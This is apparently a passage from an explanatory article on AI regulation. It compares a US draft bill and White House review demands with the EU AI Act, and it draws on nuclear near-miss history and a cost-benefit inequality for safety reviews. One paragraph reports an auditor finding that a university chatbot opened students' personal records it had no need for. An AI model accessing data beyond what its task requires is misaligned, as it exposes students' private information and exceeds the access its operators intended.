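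The draft bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, it will fall about fifteenfold in that time. The draft has one Republican sponsor and, like any bill, would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In the meantime, a White House body called the SI Force has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

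### Europe's published rules

The European Union has taken nearly the opposite approach. Its AI Act is a public statute, and companies can challenge decisions made under it in court. Developers of the largest models must notify the European Commission, assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. But developers do not need its approval before releasing a model, whereas the United States has an approval step but no published rules.

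Europe's rules also leave gaps. August, an AI auditor, found that a university's chatbot had been opening students' personal records without needing them. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it. Under the Act, the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems starts only in December 2027, and it would not cover a harmless near miss like this one. August wants companies to register advanced models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and give independent auditors access to their test environments.

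Nuclear history strongly supports reporting near misses. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there, who had not been clearly warned about the earlier accident, made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

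### Did regulation stifle nuclear power?

American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The next reactors they ordered and finished, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget. Critics blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If they are right, regulation caused a serious loss. One large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. A 2007 estimate for Europe found that coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. At that rate, generating the same electricity from coal would kill about 200 people a year.

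Regulation was only one cause of the decline, and its role is clearest where rules kept changing. Reactor orders fell from more than 20 in 1974 to four in 1975, the NRC's first year, but by then growth in electricity demand had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. Researchers at MIT later attributed over half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. Some of that supervision was a response to safety rules, and rule changes during construction forced expensive rework.

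The Chernobyl disaster shows the danger of doing without an independent regulator. The Soviet state designed, promoted, ran and inspected the plant. In 1983 Soviet engineers found that inserting the control rods in that type of reactor could briefly increase its power. The operators at Chernobyl did not know this in April 1986, when they pressed the emergency shutdown button and the reactor exploded.

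A simple inequality helps in comparing the two costs for AI. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth *B* a year, a safety review delays it by *d* years, and a catastrophe would cost *C*. The review is worth the delay if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

*dB* / *C*.

If a model's worst failure would wipe out a thousand years of its benefits, a one-month review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that failure by more than about one in 12,000. If the failure would wipe out only one year's benefits, the review would have to lower the chance by more than 8 percentage points. Strict licensing therefore makes sense for the few models that might lead to superintelligence, but very little sense for a university's chatbot. Nuclear regulators make the same distinction: a power station needs a licence that takes years to obtain, but households need no licence for smoke detectors,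 many of which contain a tiny amount of radioactive americium.

The inequality leaves out competition. If American models are delayed and Chinese ones are not, China gets some of the benefits and the risk remains. War on the Rocks warns that each unpredictable pause pushes foreign customers towards Chinese models, yet recommends the kind of formal regulator that the June order disclaimed. Customers can plan far more easily around a review with a fixed deadline than around a letter that arrives at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.
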